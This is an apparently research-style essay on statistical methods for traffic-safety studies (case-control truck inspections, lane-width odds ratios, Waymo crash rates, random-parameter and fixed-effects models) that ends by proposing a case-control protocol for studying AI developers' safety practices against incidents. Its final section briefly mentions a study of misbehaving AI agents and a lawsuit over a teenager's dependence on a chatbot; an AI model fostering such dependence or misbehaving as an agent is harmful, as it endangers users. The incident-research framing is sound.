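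The estimate for antilock brakes has a similar problem. Trucks with them had 65% lower odds of a crash, but American rules had required them on new tractors since 1997, so tractors without them were usually old and the comparison is partly between new and old trucks. The odds ratios for other safety equipment were all below 1 but too imprecise to be of much use. For example, the ratio for electronic devices that record driving hours was 0.66, with an interval of 0.40 to 1.09. Teoh and colleagues had to stop at 197 pairs because crash rates were falling and they ran short of time and money.

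### A thousand variables and no controls

The Large Truck Crash Causation Study produced a much richer dataset but had no controls. According to FMCSA, the federal agency that regulates trucking companies, its database covers 963 crashes and has more than 1,000 variables on the drivers, vehicles and surroundings. Because investigators inspected only trucks that had crashed, the data cannot show whether a defect is more common among those trucks than among others on the road.

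Researchers found a partial substitute in the crash data. For each crash, investigators had identified the "critical event", the last action that made the crash unavoidable, and the vehicle responsible for it. As Teoh and colleagues recount, Blower and others found in 2010 that trucks with badly adjusted brakes were 1.8 times as likely as other trucks to be that vehicle. This is evidence that brakes matter, but it does not estimate how much bad brakes raise the risk of a crash. A defect that doubled the rate of every kind of crash would not show up in this comparison.

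FMCSA notes that the data can support estimates of a factor's relative risk when some of the crashes can serve as a control group because the factor has no effect on them. For brakes, these might be crashes in which another vehicle ran into a stationary truck. A company-wide practice such as driver training could affect almost any crash, so it is hard to think of a suitable control group.

### Stretches of road without crashes

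Roads are easier to study than trucks in one respect, because the authorities already have a list of them and count the traffic. The Federal Highway Administration's *Safety Evaluation of Lane and Shoulder Width Combinations* (2009) used data on every rural, two-lane, undivided road segment in Pennsylvania and Washington. The study was meant to help highway engineers, who often have to divide a fixed width of pavement between lanes and shoulders. The researchers matched segments on daily traffic and length, then adjusted for speed limit and some other features. The main analysis covered crashes that lane width could plausibly affect, such as head-on collisions and cars running off the road.

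The odds ratios below compare some of the combinations with 12-foot lanes and 6-foot shoulders. The numbers of segments are in brackets. The last column comes from an earlier Texas study that used a different method.

| Lane and shoulder width | Pennsylvania | Washington | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 ft and 3 ft | 1.13 (3,510) | 1.95 (60) | 1.22 |
| 11 ft and 2 ft | 1.12 (2,649) | 1.79 (449) | 1.13 |
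| 12 ft and 1 ft | 1.85 (135) | 1.71 (33) | 1.09 |
| 12 ft and 4 ft | 1.04 (2,986) | 1.07 (529) | 1.03 |
| 10 ft and 7 ft | 1.96 (54) | 0.00 (1) | 1.08 |
| 10 ft and 8 ft | 0.38 (42) | 0.47 (14) | 1.05 |

For 10-foot lanes with 3-foot shoulders, the odds of a crash are 13% higher than the baseline in Pennsylvania and 95% higher in Washington. Washington had only 60 such segments, so its estimate deserves little weight. Small samples also produced implausible results. In Pennsylvania, adding one foot to a 7-foot shoulder appears to cut the odds by 80%, and Washington's single segment with 10-foot lanes and 7-foot shoulders gives an odds ratio of zero.

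Sample size may not fully explain the difference. For roads with 11-foot lanes and 2-foot shoulders, Washington's estimate is far above Pennsylvania's, even though it comes from 449 segments. Washington's analysis adjusted for bends and hills, while Pennsylvania's did not. If narrow roads tend to have more bends, this adjustment should have lowered Washington's estimates. The two states' roads may differ in ways that neither analysis recorded.

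The Pennsylvania estimates based on thousands of segments are close to those from Texas. The researchers called the similarity remarkable, given how much the data and methods differed, and it is some reassurance that the case-control estimates are reasonable. A draft of the Highway Safety Manual, a reference book for engineers, generally gave higher values, such as 1.53 for 10-foot lanes with 3-foot shoulders.

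Neither state's data showed clearly whether lanes or shoulders should get the extra width. A trend appeared only after the researchers replaced six of the 18 Pennsylvania estimates with figures from Texas. They then concluded that for pavements 26 to 32 feet wide, 12-foot lanes have 3% to 6% fewer crashes than 10-foot lanes. Except at 28 feet, this compares an estimate from one state with one from the other. At 34 feet, the reported 22% advantage for 11-foot lanes is Pennsylvania's 0.84 divided by Texas's 1.08. Mixing estimates this way could easily produce differences of a few per cent by accident, so even with thousands of segments, the design could not settle a question about small effects.

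### Self-driving crashes matched with human ones

*A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) matched each of 548 self-driving car crashes in California with five crashes of human-driven cars. The crashes in each set happened on the same type of road, at the same place or a similar one within five miles, and the study also controlled for day of the week and time of day. The researchers then used conditional logit to find which features were more common in the self-driving crashes.

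In this study, the "cases" are self-driving cars that crashed and the "controls" are human-driven cars that also crashed. A human-driven car could not have become a case, so the controls do not come from the source population of the cases, which changes what the odds ratio means.

Suppose that self-driving cars drive M₁ miles at dawn or dusk and M₀ miles at other times, with R₁ and R₀ crashes per mile. They have M₁R₁ crashes at dawn or dusk and M₀R₀ at other times. With m and r for the miles and crash rates of human drivers, the odds ratio for dawn or dusk is

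(M₁R₁ / M₀R₀) ÷ (m₁r₁ / m₀r₀)

If engineers made the self-driving cars ten times safer in all conditions, R₁ and R₀ would both fall by a factor of ten, and the odds ratio would stay the same. The odds ratio therefore contains no information about whether self-driving cars crash more or less than human drivers overall. It also depends on how much each group drives at dawn and dusk. If both groups divide their miles in the same way, the miles cancel and the odds ratio becomes

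(R₁ / r₁) ÷ (R₀ / r₀)

This is how self-driving cars compare with human drivers at dawn and dusk, relative to how they compare at other times. An invented example, in which each group drives 10 million miles at dawn or dusk and 90 million at other times, shows how misleading it can be:

| | Crashes at dawn or dusk | Crashes at other times |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars | 20 | 90 |
| Human drivers | 40 | 360 |

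The odds ratio is (20/90) ÷ (40/360) = 2, even though the self-driving cars have half as many crashes as the human drivers at dawn and dusk over the same distance. The ratio is above 1 only because their advantage is larger the rest of the time, when they have a quarter as many crashes.

Abdel-Aty and Ding say they aimed to compare the characteristics of self-driving and human-driven car crashes, "rather than comparing accidents and non-accidents", because the mileages were too unequal for a direct comparison. But they also conclude that self-driving cars are generally safer in most scenarios, and that their risk of a crash is 5.25 times that of human-driven cars at dawn and dusk and almost twice as high when turning. The design cannot support either conclusion, because it includes only crashes. In addition, a person was in control of the self-driving car in 72% of the crashes in the full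 dataset in which one rear-ended a human-driven car.

The figure for dawn and dusk is doubtful even as a comparison of crash types. In the full data, dawn and dusk accounted for 3.5% of automated-vehicle crashes, including those of cars with driver assistance, and 4.9% of human ones. In the supplement that Abdel-Aty and Ding published, the share among the 548 matched cases is lower still, at 2.55%, or about 14 crashes. The supplement's shares allow a rough check on several of the results:

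| Feature | Share of the 548 self-driving crashes | Share of all human crashes | Odds ratio from the shares | Published odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 2.9% | 5.2% | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| Dawn or dusk | 2.6% | 4.9% | 0.51 | 5.25 |
| Turning | 10.8% | 10.5% | 1.03 | 1.99 |
| Entering a traffic lane | 9.0% | 3.0% | 3.18 | 0.27 |
| Running off the road | 1.8% | 1.7% | 1.07 | 0.02 |

The two sets of odds ratios can differ because the published ones adjust for the other features and use only the matched human crashes. Pearce's example showed that such a correction can reverse an association. But here two of the five results change direction, and the result for running off the road changes by a factor of about 50. An unadjusted odds ratio of 5.25 for dawn or dusk would require that only about 0.5% of the matched controls crashed at those times, a tenth of the share among human crashes in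 general. The supplement does not give the shares for the matched controls, so readers cannot check whether theirs was that low.

The study also matched crashes on time of day. Two crashes on the same road at the same hour will usually have happened in the same light, and a matched set with no difference in light drops out of the calculation. The estimate must come from the few sets in which the light differed, perhaps because the crashes happened in different seasons or because the police and the companies recorded twilight differently. With about 14 cases at dawn or dusk, a handful of such records could change the result considerably.

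### Crash types without a claim about risk

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) also compares self-driving crashes with human ones, but Jang states that the comparison covers the mix of crashes, not their frequency. It uses 828 incidents from 2021 to 2024 that companies had to report to the federal road safety regulator. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up a smaller share of driverless-car crashes than of human crashes, at 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share, depending on which incidents count as serious enough to include. Single-vehicle crashes had 0.19 to 0.56 times the human share.

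The finding on turns seems to contradict Abdel-Aty and Ding's. Jang does not try to reconcile the two, because Abdel-Aty and Ding grouped all turns together and did not limit the self-driving crashes to cars without a human driver.

Jang also uses quasi-induced exposure, which treats some of the crashed vehicles as a sample of the traffic. The method assumes that a car can do little to avoid being hit from behind, so the struck cars roughly represent the cars on the road. Among human drivers, there is one striking car for each struck car. Among driverless cars in the more serious rear-end crashes, the ratio was 0.12, so they seldom ran into the vehicle in front. The method fails if driverless cars cause others to hit them by braking abruptly. Jang looked for signs of this in how the cars were moving at impact and found none in rear-end crashes.

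### Crash rates per mile

To find out whether self-driving cars crash less than human drivers, researchers need the number of miles driven and the same definition of a crash for both groups. Abdel-Aty and Ding's supplement lists 150 self-driving crashes in about 6 million miles in California in 2022, or 25 per million miles. For human drivers in 2019, it lists 187,211 crashes in 351 billion miles, or 0.53 per million. The first rate is 47 times the second, but the two aren't comparable because California requires companies testing self-driving cars to report damage of any amount, while the human figure includes only crashes that injured or killed someone.

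In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) dealt with this by reading the companies' reports and judging whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident to the police, ignoring the cost of damaged sensors. They kept the 22% of 736 incidents that met this test. They calculated rates only for Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, because no other company published enough mileage data for a comparison. Teoh, who also led the North Carolina truck study, works at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by insurers.

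Collision Repair Mag reports that Waymo's cars had 64 crashes in almost 50 million driverless miles, while human drivers had 900,509 in about 222 billion miles in the same cities from 2021 to 2024. That is about 1.3 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.1 for human drivers, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the gap was largest in Phoenix (76%) and Los Angeles (71%) and much smaller in San Francisco (35%). In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, but its cars had driven only about 555,000 miles there, and human drivers would have had about two crashes over that distance. Overall, Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

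The researchers' judgements about which incidents people would report were subjective, although at least two of the three had to agree on each one. They left out freeways, where driverless Waymo cars did not yet operate, but could not match on time of day because the human mileage data do not include it. It would take fairly large errors of this kind to erase the 68% gap, but smaller ones could erase the 35% gap in San Francisco.

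Other sources report similar results. Jang summarises a 2025 analysis by Kusano and colleagues of 56.7 million Waymo miles, in which crashes between vehicles at intersections fell the most. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a comparison of insurance claims, which do not depend on police reports. Over 25.3 million miles, it found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries. According to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026), Waymo reported in September 2026 that its cars had 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%. That implies about 185 such crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,026. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*,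 gives the distance as 271 million driverless miles. The 82% is Waymo's own estimate, but it is very close to the 81% that IIHS found for earlier years.

These comparisons answer the question that the matched study of crashes could not, at least for Waymo in the cities where it operates. They do not show which of Waymo's practices account for the difference. To find that out, researchers would need to compare companies or deployments with different practices, but the other robotaxi companies have published little or no mileage data.

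## How does traffic safety handle factors it cannot observe?

Crash databases leave out much of what causes crashes. They usually record a driver's age and whether the road was wet, but not how cautious the driver is or how the driver reacts to rain. Researchers call these unrecorded differences unobserved heterogeneity.

These differences can cause two problems. First, a road feature may work better in some places than in others for unrecorded reasons, so a single coefficient describes only its average effect. Second, a hidden factor may influence both where the feature is present and where crashes happen, which makes it an unmeasured confounder and makes even the estimated average wrong. The most popular models in traffic safety deal with varying effects. They do not remove confounding, although people easily assume they do.

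### Effects that vary between units

The regressions described so far use one coefficient, β, for all units. A random-parameter model gives each unit i its own coefficient:

βᵢ = b + σνᵢ

Here b is the average effect, νᵢ is a random number, usually from a standard normal distribution, and σ measures how much the effect varies. Researchers normally have too little data on each unit to estimate every βᵢ, so they estimate only b and σ. To do this, they average the probability of each outcome over all the values that βᵢ could take:

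P(outcome) = ∫ P(outcome | β) f(β) dβ

where f is the assumed distribution of β. The integral has no simple solution, so software approximates it with many simulated values of β. If σ is not clearly different from zero, researchers go back to a single coefficient.

*Cross-vehicle injury spillovers of ADAS functions* (Anowar, Abdel-Aty and colleagues, 2026) applied such a model to 2,273 rear-end crashes in Texas. It used a probit regression, a close relative of logistic regression, to estimate whether each driver was injured. Only two coefficients varied between crashes. For crashes near intersections or driveways, the coefficient for injury to the driver in front had a mean of −0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.69. With a single fixed coefficient, the location would probably have appeared to make no difference. But if the effects follow a normal distribution, the location raised the chance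 of injury in about 48% of these crashes and lowered it in the other 52%.

Those percentages depend heavily on the assumed normal distribution. Anowar and colleagues also tried triangular and uniform distributions, and none of the three fit the data clearly better than the others. The improvement over a model without random parameters fell just short of the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

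The intercept can vary too. *Capturing Road-Level Heterogeneity in Crash Severity on Rural Two-Lane Highways* (2025) gives each road j its own random intercept uⱼ and its own random slope vⱼ:

log odds = α + uⱼ + (β + vⱼ)x

A road with a large positive uⱼ is more dangerous than its recorded features predict, so highway engineers might want to inspect it. Knowing this is useful even if nobody knows what is wrong with the road.

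### Averages that depend on recorded factors

Part of the variation often has a recorded explanation. Researchers can let both the mean and the spread of the effect depend on a recorded factor z:

βᵢ = b + θzᵢ + σᵢνᵢ, with σᵢ = σ exp(ωzᵢ)

Mannering, Shankar and Bhat (2016) illustrate this in *Unobserved Heterogeneity and the Statistical Analysis of Highway Accident Data* with a finding by Kim, Ulfarsson and others. In single-vehicle crashes, newer vehicles were associated with less severe injuries, but the reduction was smaller for men than for women. If z is 1 for men, θ captures this difference in averages. The term ω would let the benefit of a newer vehicle vary more among men than among women, which might happen because some men drive much more aggressively than others.

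The term θz is an interaction between two recorded variables. Mannering and colleagues advise researchers to look for such recorded explanations before they treat variation as random. They also warn that a badly specified model can create the appearance of random variation. For example, crashes may rise quickly with traffic on quiet roads and slowly on busy ones. If researchers fit a straight line, the effect of traffic will seem to vary randomly between roads. *On the need to address fixed-parameter issues before applying random parameters* (2023) uses simulated data to argue that researchers should fix such problems before they apply random parameters.

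### Hidden groups

Latent-class models assume that the units belong to a few hidden groups, each with its own coefficients. If πc is the probability of belonging to group c, then

P(outcome) = Σ πc P(outcome | βc)

The probabilities πc can depend on recorded features. Researchers no longer have to assume that effects follow a normal distribution, but they have to choose the number of groups, and they assume that effects are the same within each group. Mannering and colleagues note that models with more than three or four groups can be extremely difficult to estimate.

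Researchers have recently used latent classes to study whether coefficients change over time. Mannering (2018), in *Temporal instability and the analysis of highway accident data*, points out that virtually every statistical analysis of crashes assumes they do not. He draws on psychology, neuroscience and economics to argue that people's behaviour changes too much for this to be a safe assumption. However, Bhowmik, Pervaz and colleagues (2026), in *An exploratory latent segmentation approach to account for temporally shifting parameters*, compared American crashes from 2003, 2009 and 2015 and found that the coefficients changed mainly in a group of crashes with a low risk of injury and stayed stable in the higher-risk group. AI systems change much faster than cars, so an estimate of what outside testing achieved two years ago might already be out of date.

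### A turn lane that seems to cause crashes

None of these models deals with confounding. Suppose, for example, that a highway department has 1,000 intersections, and that a left-turn lane cuts any intersection's yearly crash risk by 30%. Without a lane, the risk is 20% at the 500 dangerous intersections and 5% at the other 500. Because the department has tried to put lanes where people need them, 80% of the dangerous intersections have one, compared with 20% of the others.

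| | Intersections | Risk of a crash | Expected crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous, with lane | 400 | 14% | 56 |
| Dangerous, no lane | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Ordinary, with lane | 100 | 3.5% | 3.5 |
| Ordinary, no lane | 400 | 5% | 20 |

The 500 intersections with lanes have 59.5 expected crashes, a risk of 11.9%. The 500 without lanes have 40, a risk of 8%. Anyone who compares the two groups will conclude that lanes raise the risk by about half.

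If the department's records showed which intersections were dangerous, an analyst could compare like with like and find the 30% reduction. Suppose they do not. Without their lanes, the 500 intersections that have them would have had a risk of 17%, because most of them are dangerous. The observed difference of 3.9 percentage points is therefore the sum of the true effect and the difference in underlying danger:

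11.9 − 8 = (11.9 − 17) + (17 − 8) = −5.1 + 9.0

A random-parameter model cannot separate these two parts. The data show only a risk of 8% without a lane and 11.9% with one. For any value of σ, some value of b makes the average risk with a lane equal 11.9%, so the model always implies that lanes add 3.9 points on average. The model allows the effect to be larger at some intersections than at others, but its estimate of the average effect is still wrong.

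The underlying problem is an assumption about the hidden part of the model. Researchers who use random intercepts, for example, assume that a site's unrecorded danger is unrelated to the recorded variables, which Mannering and colleagues call "a rather strong assumption". It is false here, since 80% of the intersections with lanes are dangerous, compared with 20% of those without.

In the turn-lane example, random parameters do not reduce the bias at all, though traffic researchers sometimes expect more from these models. In their 2016 review, Mannering and colleagues write that the models reduce the harm from omitted variables, but accept that omitting important ones remains a problem. *Big Data, Traditional Data and the Tradeoffs between Prediction and Causality* (Mannering, Bhat and colleagues, 2020) suggests that random parameters could also reduce the bias from having too many risky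 drivers in crash data. A latent-class model could do better in the turn-lane example if it had several years of crashes for each intersection and allowed intersections with turn lanes to be more likely to belong to the dangerous group. The improvement would come from modelling the link between turn lanes and danger, which the usual random-parameter model assumes does not exist.

A flexible model cannot correct for an unsuitable sample. Abdel-Aty and Ding ran a random-parameter logit on their full set of self-driving and human crashes, and only the coefficient for the day of the week varied. The coefficients for turning and for dawn or dusk were still positive, but they do not support the paper's claims about risk, because the full set also contained only crashes.

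### Modelling how sites are chosen

The same paradox appears with real turn lanes. *Modeling crash types* (2006) found that intersections with turning lanes had more crashes of every type it considered. Kim and Washington studied left-turn lanes at intersections in Georgia in *The significance of endogeneity problems in crash models* (2006). In an ordinary model, the lanes appeared to contribute to crashes in which one vehicle hits another at an angle. Kim and Washington suspected that crash counts and traffic had influenced where engineers built the lanes. When they corrected for this, they found that the lanes reduced these crashes.

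Corrections of this kind add an equation for how a site comes to have the feature. A simple version is:

- A site has a lane if γw + e₁ > 0.
- The log of its expected crashes is α + βL + δx + e₂, where L is 1 if it has a lane.

The variables w and x are recorded, while e₁ and e₂ stand for everything else that influences the decision and the crashes. If engineers know about dangers that the database does not record, e₁ and e₂ will be positively correlated. Researchers can estimate this correlation and try to remove its contribution to β. Some use a two-step method that follows the economist James Heckman, and others estimate both equations together.

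According to the 2020 paper by Mannering and colleagues, researchers have used joint models for seat belts as well. People who don't wear belts may also drive more aggressively, so a simple comparison of injuries could exaggerate how much belts protect people.

It is hard to separate the effect of the lane from the correlation between e₁ and e₂. A variable that influences whether a site gets a lane but is otherwise unrelated to crashes, such as a construction grant that some counties won by lottery, helps to separate them. Joint models can do without such a variable by relying on the assumed distributions of e₁ and e₂. This seems a fragile basis for a causal claim, since the data may not reveal it if those assumptions are wrong. Kim and Washington could at least compare their corrected estimate with what engineers expected, but for most AI developer practices nobody has a well-founded expectation.

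### Fixed effects

Fixed-effects models avoid the assumption that hidden danger is unrelated to the feature. They need repeated observations of the same sites. For site i in year t,

log odds = αᵢ + βxᵢₜ

Each site has its own intercept αᵢ, as in a random-intercept model, but here αᵢ can be related to x in any way. Conditional logit cancels αᵢ, just as it cancels the intercept of a matched set.

Suppose the highway department builds lanes at all 500 intersections that lacked them, and nothing else changes. The expected number of intersections with a crash falls from 40 in the year before to 28 in the year after. In the fixed-effects analysis, each intersection is a matched pair of two years. About 36.5 intersections would have a crash only in the year before and 24.5 only in the year after, which gives an odds ratio of 0.67, close to the true risk ratio of 0.70. It no longer matters which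 intersections are dangerous, because each is compared only with itself. The estimate from a random-intercept model of all 1,000 intersections would be based partly on the misleading comparison between intersections.

With this approach, intersections that never change provide no information about the effect of a lane, although they can help estimate the general trend in crashes. The method also removes only hidden factors that stay constant. If the department lowered speed limits when it built the lanes, the estimate would combine the effects of both changes. Mannering and colleagues question whether fixed-effects results apply beyond the data used to produce them, partly because drivers' behaviour shifts over time.

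Researchers who want to study varying effects can combine the two approaches. A method named after the economist Yair Mundlak adds each unit's average of x to a random-parameter model:

log odds = α + βᵢxᵢₜ + δx̄ᵢ + uᵢ

The average x̄ᵢ accounts for unobserved differences between units that usually have the feature and units that rarely do. The coefficient βᵢ then mainly reflects how outcomes differ within the same unit between times with the feature and times without it.

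Choi, Yoo and Lee (2026), in *Do E-Scooter Speed Governance Policies Reduce Harsh Acceleration and Deceleration?*, tested a model of this kind against a real intervention. They used data on 19.5 million trips by about a million riders of shared e-scooters in South Korea. Riders could choose a "turbo" mode without a speed limiter or slower modes on the same scooters. Turbo trips averaged 0.48 harsh accelerations, and standard-mode trips averaged 0.23. Some of this gap could be due to aggressive riders preferring turbo, so the model included each rider's average behaviour and let the effect of the mode vary between riders.

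In December 2023 the operator removed turbo everywhere. Choi and colleagues compared the changes in cities where turbo had been popular with those in cities where it had not. Harsh acceleration and braking both became less common, and the reductions were of the same order of magnitude as the model had predicted. This is encouraging, but it leaves room for substantial error. A rider might also choose turbo when he is late and would ride harshly in any mode. Neither his average nor a fixed effect would capture that.

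### Sites chosen after a bad year

Fixed effects also fail when a site gets a new feature because of recent crashes that were partly bad luck. Suppose the department has money for only 40 lanes and builds them at the 40 intersections without lanes that had a crash last year. On average, 20 of these are dangerous and 20 are ordinary. Even without the lanes, they would have only 5 crashes the next year (20 × 20% + 20 × 5%). With the lanes, they have 3.5. A simple before-after comparison would show a fall from 40 to 3.5, or 91%, although the lanes prevented only 30% of the crashes that would otherwise have happened.

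This is regression to the mean. A site with an unusually bad year will probably have a better one next, whatever anyone does. *A Hierarchical Bayes Approach to Adjust for Selection Bias in Before-After Analyses* (2017) divides the before-after change into the effect of the policy, the change that would have happened anyway, and the part created by choosing bad sites. With the numbers above, and no general trend:

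3.5 − 40 = (3.5 − 5) + (5 − 5) + (5 − 40) = −1.5 + 0 − 35

The sites that the department did not choose are a poor comparison because their crash counts regress upward toward the mean. The other 460 intersections without lanes had no crashes last year but would have about 35 the next. Comparing the treated sites with them would make the lanes look even more effective. A study of AI developers would have the same problem if companies adopted practices after incidents.

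Traffic researchers often correct for this with the empirical Bayes method. They estimate how many crashes a site would have had without the change as a weighted average:

expected crashes = w × own record + (1 − w) × average for similar sites

The weight w is the share of the variation in crash records that comes from lasting differences between sites rather than luck. Among the intersections without lanes, w is only about 4.9%, because one year of data is weak evidence about a single site. An intersection with one crash therefore has an expected 0.049 × 1 + 0.951 × 0.08 = 0.125 crashes the next year, and 40 such intersections have an expected 5. Dividing the observed 3.5 crashes by 5 gives 0.70, the true effect.

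Besides regression to the mean, traffic growth or safer cars over the same period can also distort the results of a before-after study. Elvik (2002) writes that simple before-after studies with no control for confounding "should never be trusted". Researchers often use similar untreated sites to estimate the general trend, but the safety measure may affect those sites too. *Double-Robust Estimation in Difference-in-Differences with an Application to Traffic Safety Evaluation* (2019) gives the example of rumble strips that wake a drowsy driver. If the driver then drives safely along a nearby comparison road without strips, that road has fewer crashes and the strips look less effective than they are.

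### Can comparisons between sites show causes?

Ezra Hauer, an engineer at the University of Toronto, has long doubted that regressions comparing different sites can reveal the effect of a safety measure. In *Research on the effect of road safety measures*, Hauer (1988) reduced all such research to two questions, only the first of which researchers can answer by observation: how safe a site is with the measure, and how safe the same site would have been without it.

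*Cause, effect and regression in road safety* (2010) compares published estimates of the effect of replacing simple warning signs with flashing lights at railway crossings. The before-after studies gave very consistent results, while the regression results were "all over the place". The paper accepts that the true effect might vary with local conditions, which would also explain the scatter. But the regressions used different variables, so they could not confirm or contradict one another. The paper also finds the before-after results of limited practical use, because they did not show how well the lights work at a particular kind of crossing.

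Hauer (2015), in *The Art of Regression Modeling in Road Safety*, recommends regression for estimating how dangerous a site is and how much its safety changed after an intervention. The average for similar sites in the empirical Bayes formula usually comes from such a regression. But Hauer has doubts about using regression to predict what would happen if someone changed a feature of the road.

Mannering and colleagues (2020) defend the use of imperfect predictions. An engineer may need to predict the effect of widening the shoulder of a particular kind of rural road from 4 feet to 6, and there may be no causal study of that change. Mannering and colleagues note that some critics would rather have no prediction than one from a flawed causal model, but rarely offer evidence for this view. Their defense is reasonable for planning, where a rough forecast may be better than a guess. It is less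 persuasive when it is unclear whether a change would improve or worsen safety, as it was for Georgia's turn lanes.

*Case-control and cross-sectional methods for estimating crash modification factors* (2011) gives a more favorable view of the case-control design, which this kind of research would use for AI. For lighting at intersections, a case-control analysis implied 11.4% fewer crashes and an ordinary cross-sectional regression 11.9% fewer. The paper concludes that the two methods give consistent results when applied carefully, and that they may be a workable alternative when a before-after study is impractical. However, both methods compare lit intersections with unlit ones, so a hidden difference between the two groups could distort both estimates in the same way. In the turn-lane example, the cross-sectional comparison gives a risk ratio of 1.49 and an unmatched case-control study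 would give a similar odds ratio of 1.55, but both are in the wrong direction.

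## What would be the case, the control and the practice in a study of AI developers?

The North Carolina truck study is a good starting point for a study of AI developers, because it linked individual vehicles to the companies that operated them. Most of its elements have a counterpart in AI. In this table, a deployment is one organisation's use of an AI system for one purpose, such as a bank's customer service chatbot.

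| Element | Truck study | AI study |
|---|---|---|
| Case | A truck in a crash that killed or injured someone | A deployment that contributed to a serious incident |
| Source population | Interstate carriers' heavy trucks on the state's roads | All deployments that would have become cases had they caused the same harm |
| Control | The third eligible truck to pass the crash site | A random deployment in use when the incident happened |
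| Matching | Road, direction, truck type, time | Task, sector, country, date |
| Inspection | A trooper gives both trucks the same inspection | An investigator gives both systems the same inspection |
| Condition of the unit | Bad brakes or tyres | Missing filters, excessive permissions |
| Company | The carrier and its crash record | The developer and its practices |

The inspection would be hard to copy in a study of AI developers. According to IIHS's *Safety defects and long hours contribute to large truck crashes*, the researchers worked with the State Highway Patrol, whose troopers could stop trucks that had not crashed. Outside researchers seldom have this kind of access to AI systems, especially ones that have caused no harm.

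The last row is only a rough match. A carrier operates and maintains trucks that another company built, so it is closest to an organisation that deploys an AI system, while the AI developer is more like the truck's manufacturer. The United States has many thousands of carriers but only a few large truck manufacturers, and the world has only a few developers of highly capable models. An AI study would have to record the practices of both developers and deploying organisations, and it would have far more deploying organisations to compare.

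### Developers, releases, deployments and sessions

An investigator could choose any of four units. The numbers in this table are rough guesses, except for the first row.

| Unit | How many exist | Practices that vary between units | Who could sample controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | About ten leading ones | Safety framework, whistleblower policy | Anyone, from a public list |
| Model release | Hundreds | Outside testing, staged rollout | Anyone, for public releases |
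| Customer deployment | Perhaps millions | Monitoring, permissions, human approval, choice of model | Developers and cloud companies |
| Single session | Billions | Model version, filters, tools switched on | Whoever keeps the logs |

The developer is a poor unit for this study because there are few developers to compare. The Future of Life Institute graded nine companies in its Summer 2026 AI Safety Index, and *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13. There would also be hardly any controls, because a company with hundreds of millions of users will almost certainly have had an incident. The institute lists at least one for each of the nine companies it graded, although some would not count here, such as hackers' theft of Mistral's source code.

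There are more model releases than developers, and some practices differ between releases from the same developer. For example, Anthropic ran uplift trials for Claude Opus 4.6 but not for Opus 4.7. Uplift trials are controlled experiments that measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. But a popular release has the same problem as a large developer, because it will rarely go a year without an incident.

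Customer deployments are probably the best unit for most studies, because there are many of them, most never have a serious incident, and each has a recognisable purpose. In *Matching Incidents to Use Cases*, Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton (2026) write that linking incidents to systems by tool or vendor name is the most obvious method but the least reliable. A widely used model is linked to incidents in many unrelated applications, while two applications built on different models may share the same risks. They consider intended use the most revealing basis for comparison.

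However, there is no public register of deployments to sample from. A developer can sample from its own customer accounts, and a cloud company from the customers who use models through its service. There may be no such list for open-weight models, including the leading models from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, because anyone can run a private copy without the developer knowing. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* quotes Mistral as saying that its customers decide how to adapt and deploy its models, and can build in their own safety controls. The practice being studied may then be the customer's rather than the developer's.

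Consumer chatbots need a smaller unit than the deployment, because ChatGPT would count as a single deployment with hundreds of millions of users. The unit could be the user's account. A single session would be more precise, and would suit factors that change between conversations, such as which tools the system could use. But some harms build up over many sessions, so no single session could be the case. For example, one lawsuit in the institute's evidence concerns a 14-year-old who, according to his mother, became dependent on a chatbot before his suicide.

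### A workable protocol

A study with the deployment as its unit could follow these steps:

1. Define a serious incident before looking at anyone's practices, and have at least two people judge each candidate. It helps to require harm that actually happened. The coders behind *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* agreed reasonably well on the type of harm, with a score of 0.73 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. For flags that marked a plausible worst case, a similar score was only 0.58.

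2. Fix the date. As Sidhu and colleagues point out, the European Commission's reporting template has separate fields for when an incident started, when it ended and when someone detected it, but does not formally define them. The start of the harm is the safest choice, because the developer may already have changed its practices by the time anyone detects the problem.

3. Identify the exact model and system version. Ezell and colleagues recommend that every incident report include both. Developers update their systems often, and a case without a known version can't be linked to the tests that the version went through. This requirement will exclude many incidents. *Deviant Machines* (2026), a study of misbehaving AI agents, accepted only incidents with an accessible primary source and no human-directed misuse, and coded 18 from between February and September 2026.

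4. Draw controls from the systems in use at that moment. One method is to pick a random request that a user made at about the same time and take the deployment that handled it. Busy deployments then have a higher chance of selection, just as trucks that drive more were more likely to pass the trooper. Four controls per case would be enough for most purposes.

5. Record the practices of both the case and its controls as they stood before the incident, if possible without knowing which is which. For outside testing, the relevant time is before that version's release. For monitoring, it is the day before the incident.

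6. Decide in advance which practice should prevent which type of incident. The outside tests that developers describe mostly concern biological weapons, cyberattacks and deception by the model. Many of the incidents in the institute's evidence concern self-harm or sexual images of minors, and a test for knowledge of biological weapons would not prevent those. In the truck study, too, bad brakes mattered only when the truck hit another vehicle.

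The records for steps 4 and 5 may not be kept for long. According to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic keeps inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detects a violation of its usage policies. Some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI have agreements under which the developers normally store nothing. Investigators who hear of an incident after three months could therefore find detailed records for the case but none for its controls. Developers could avoid this by setting aside the records of a small random sample of deployments every day.

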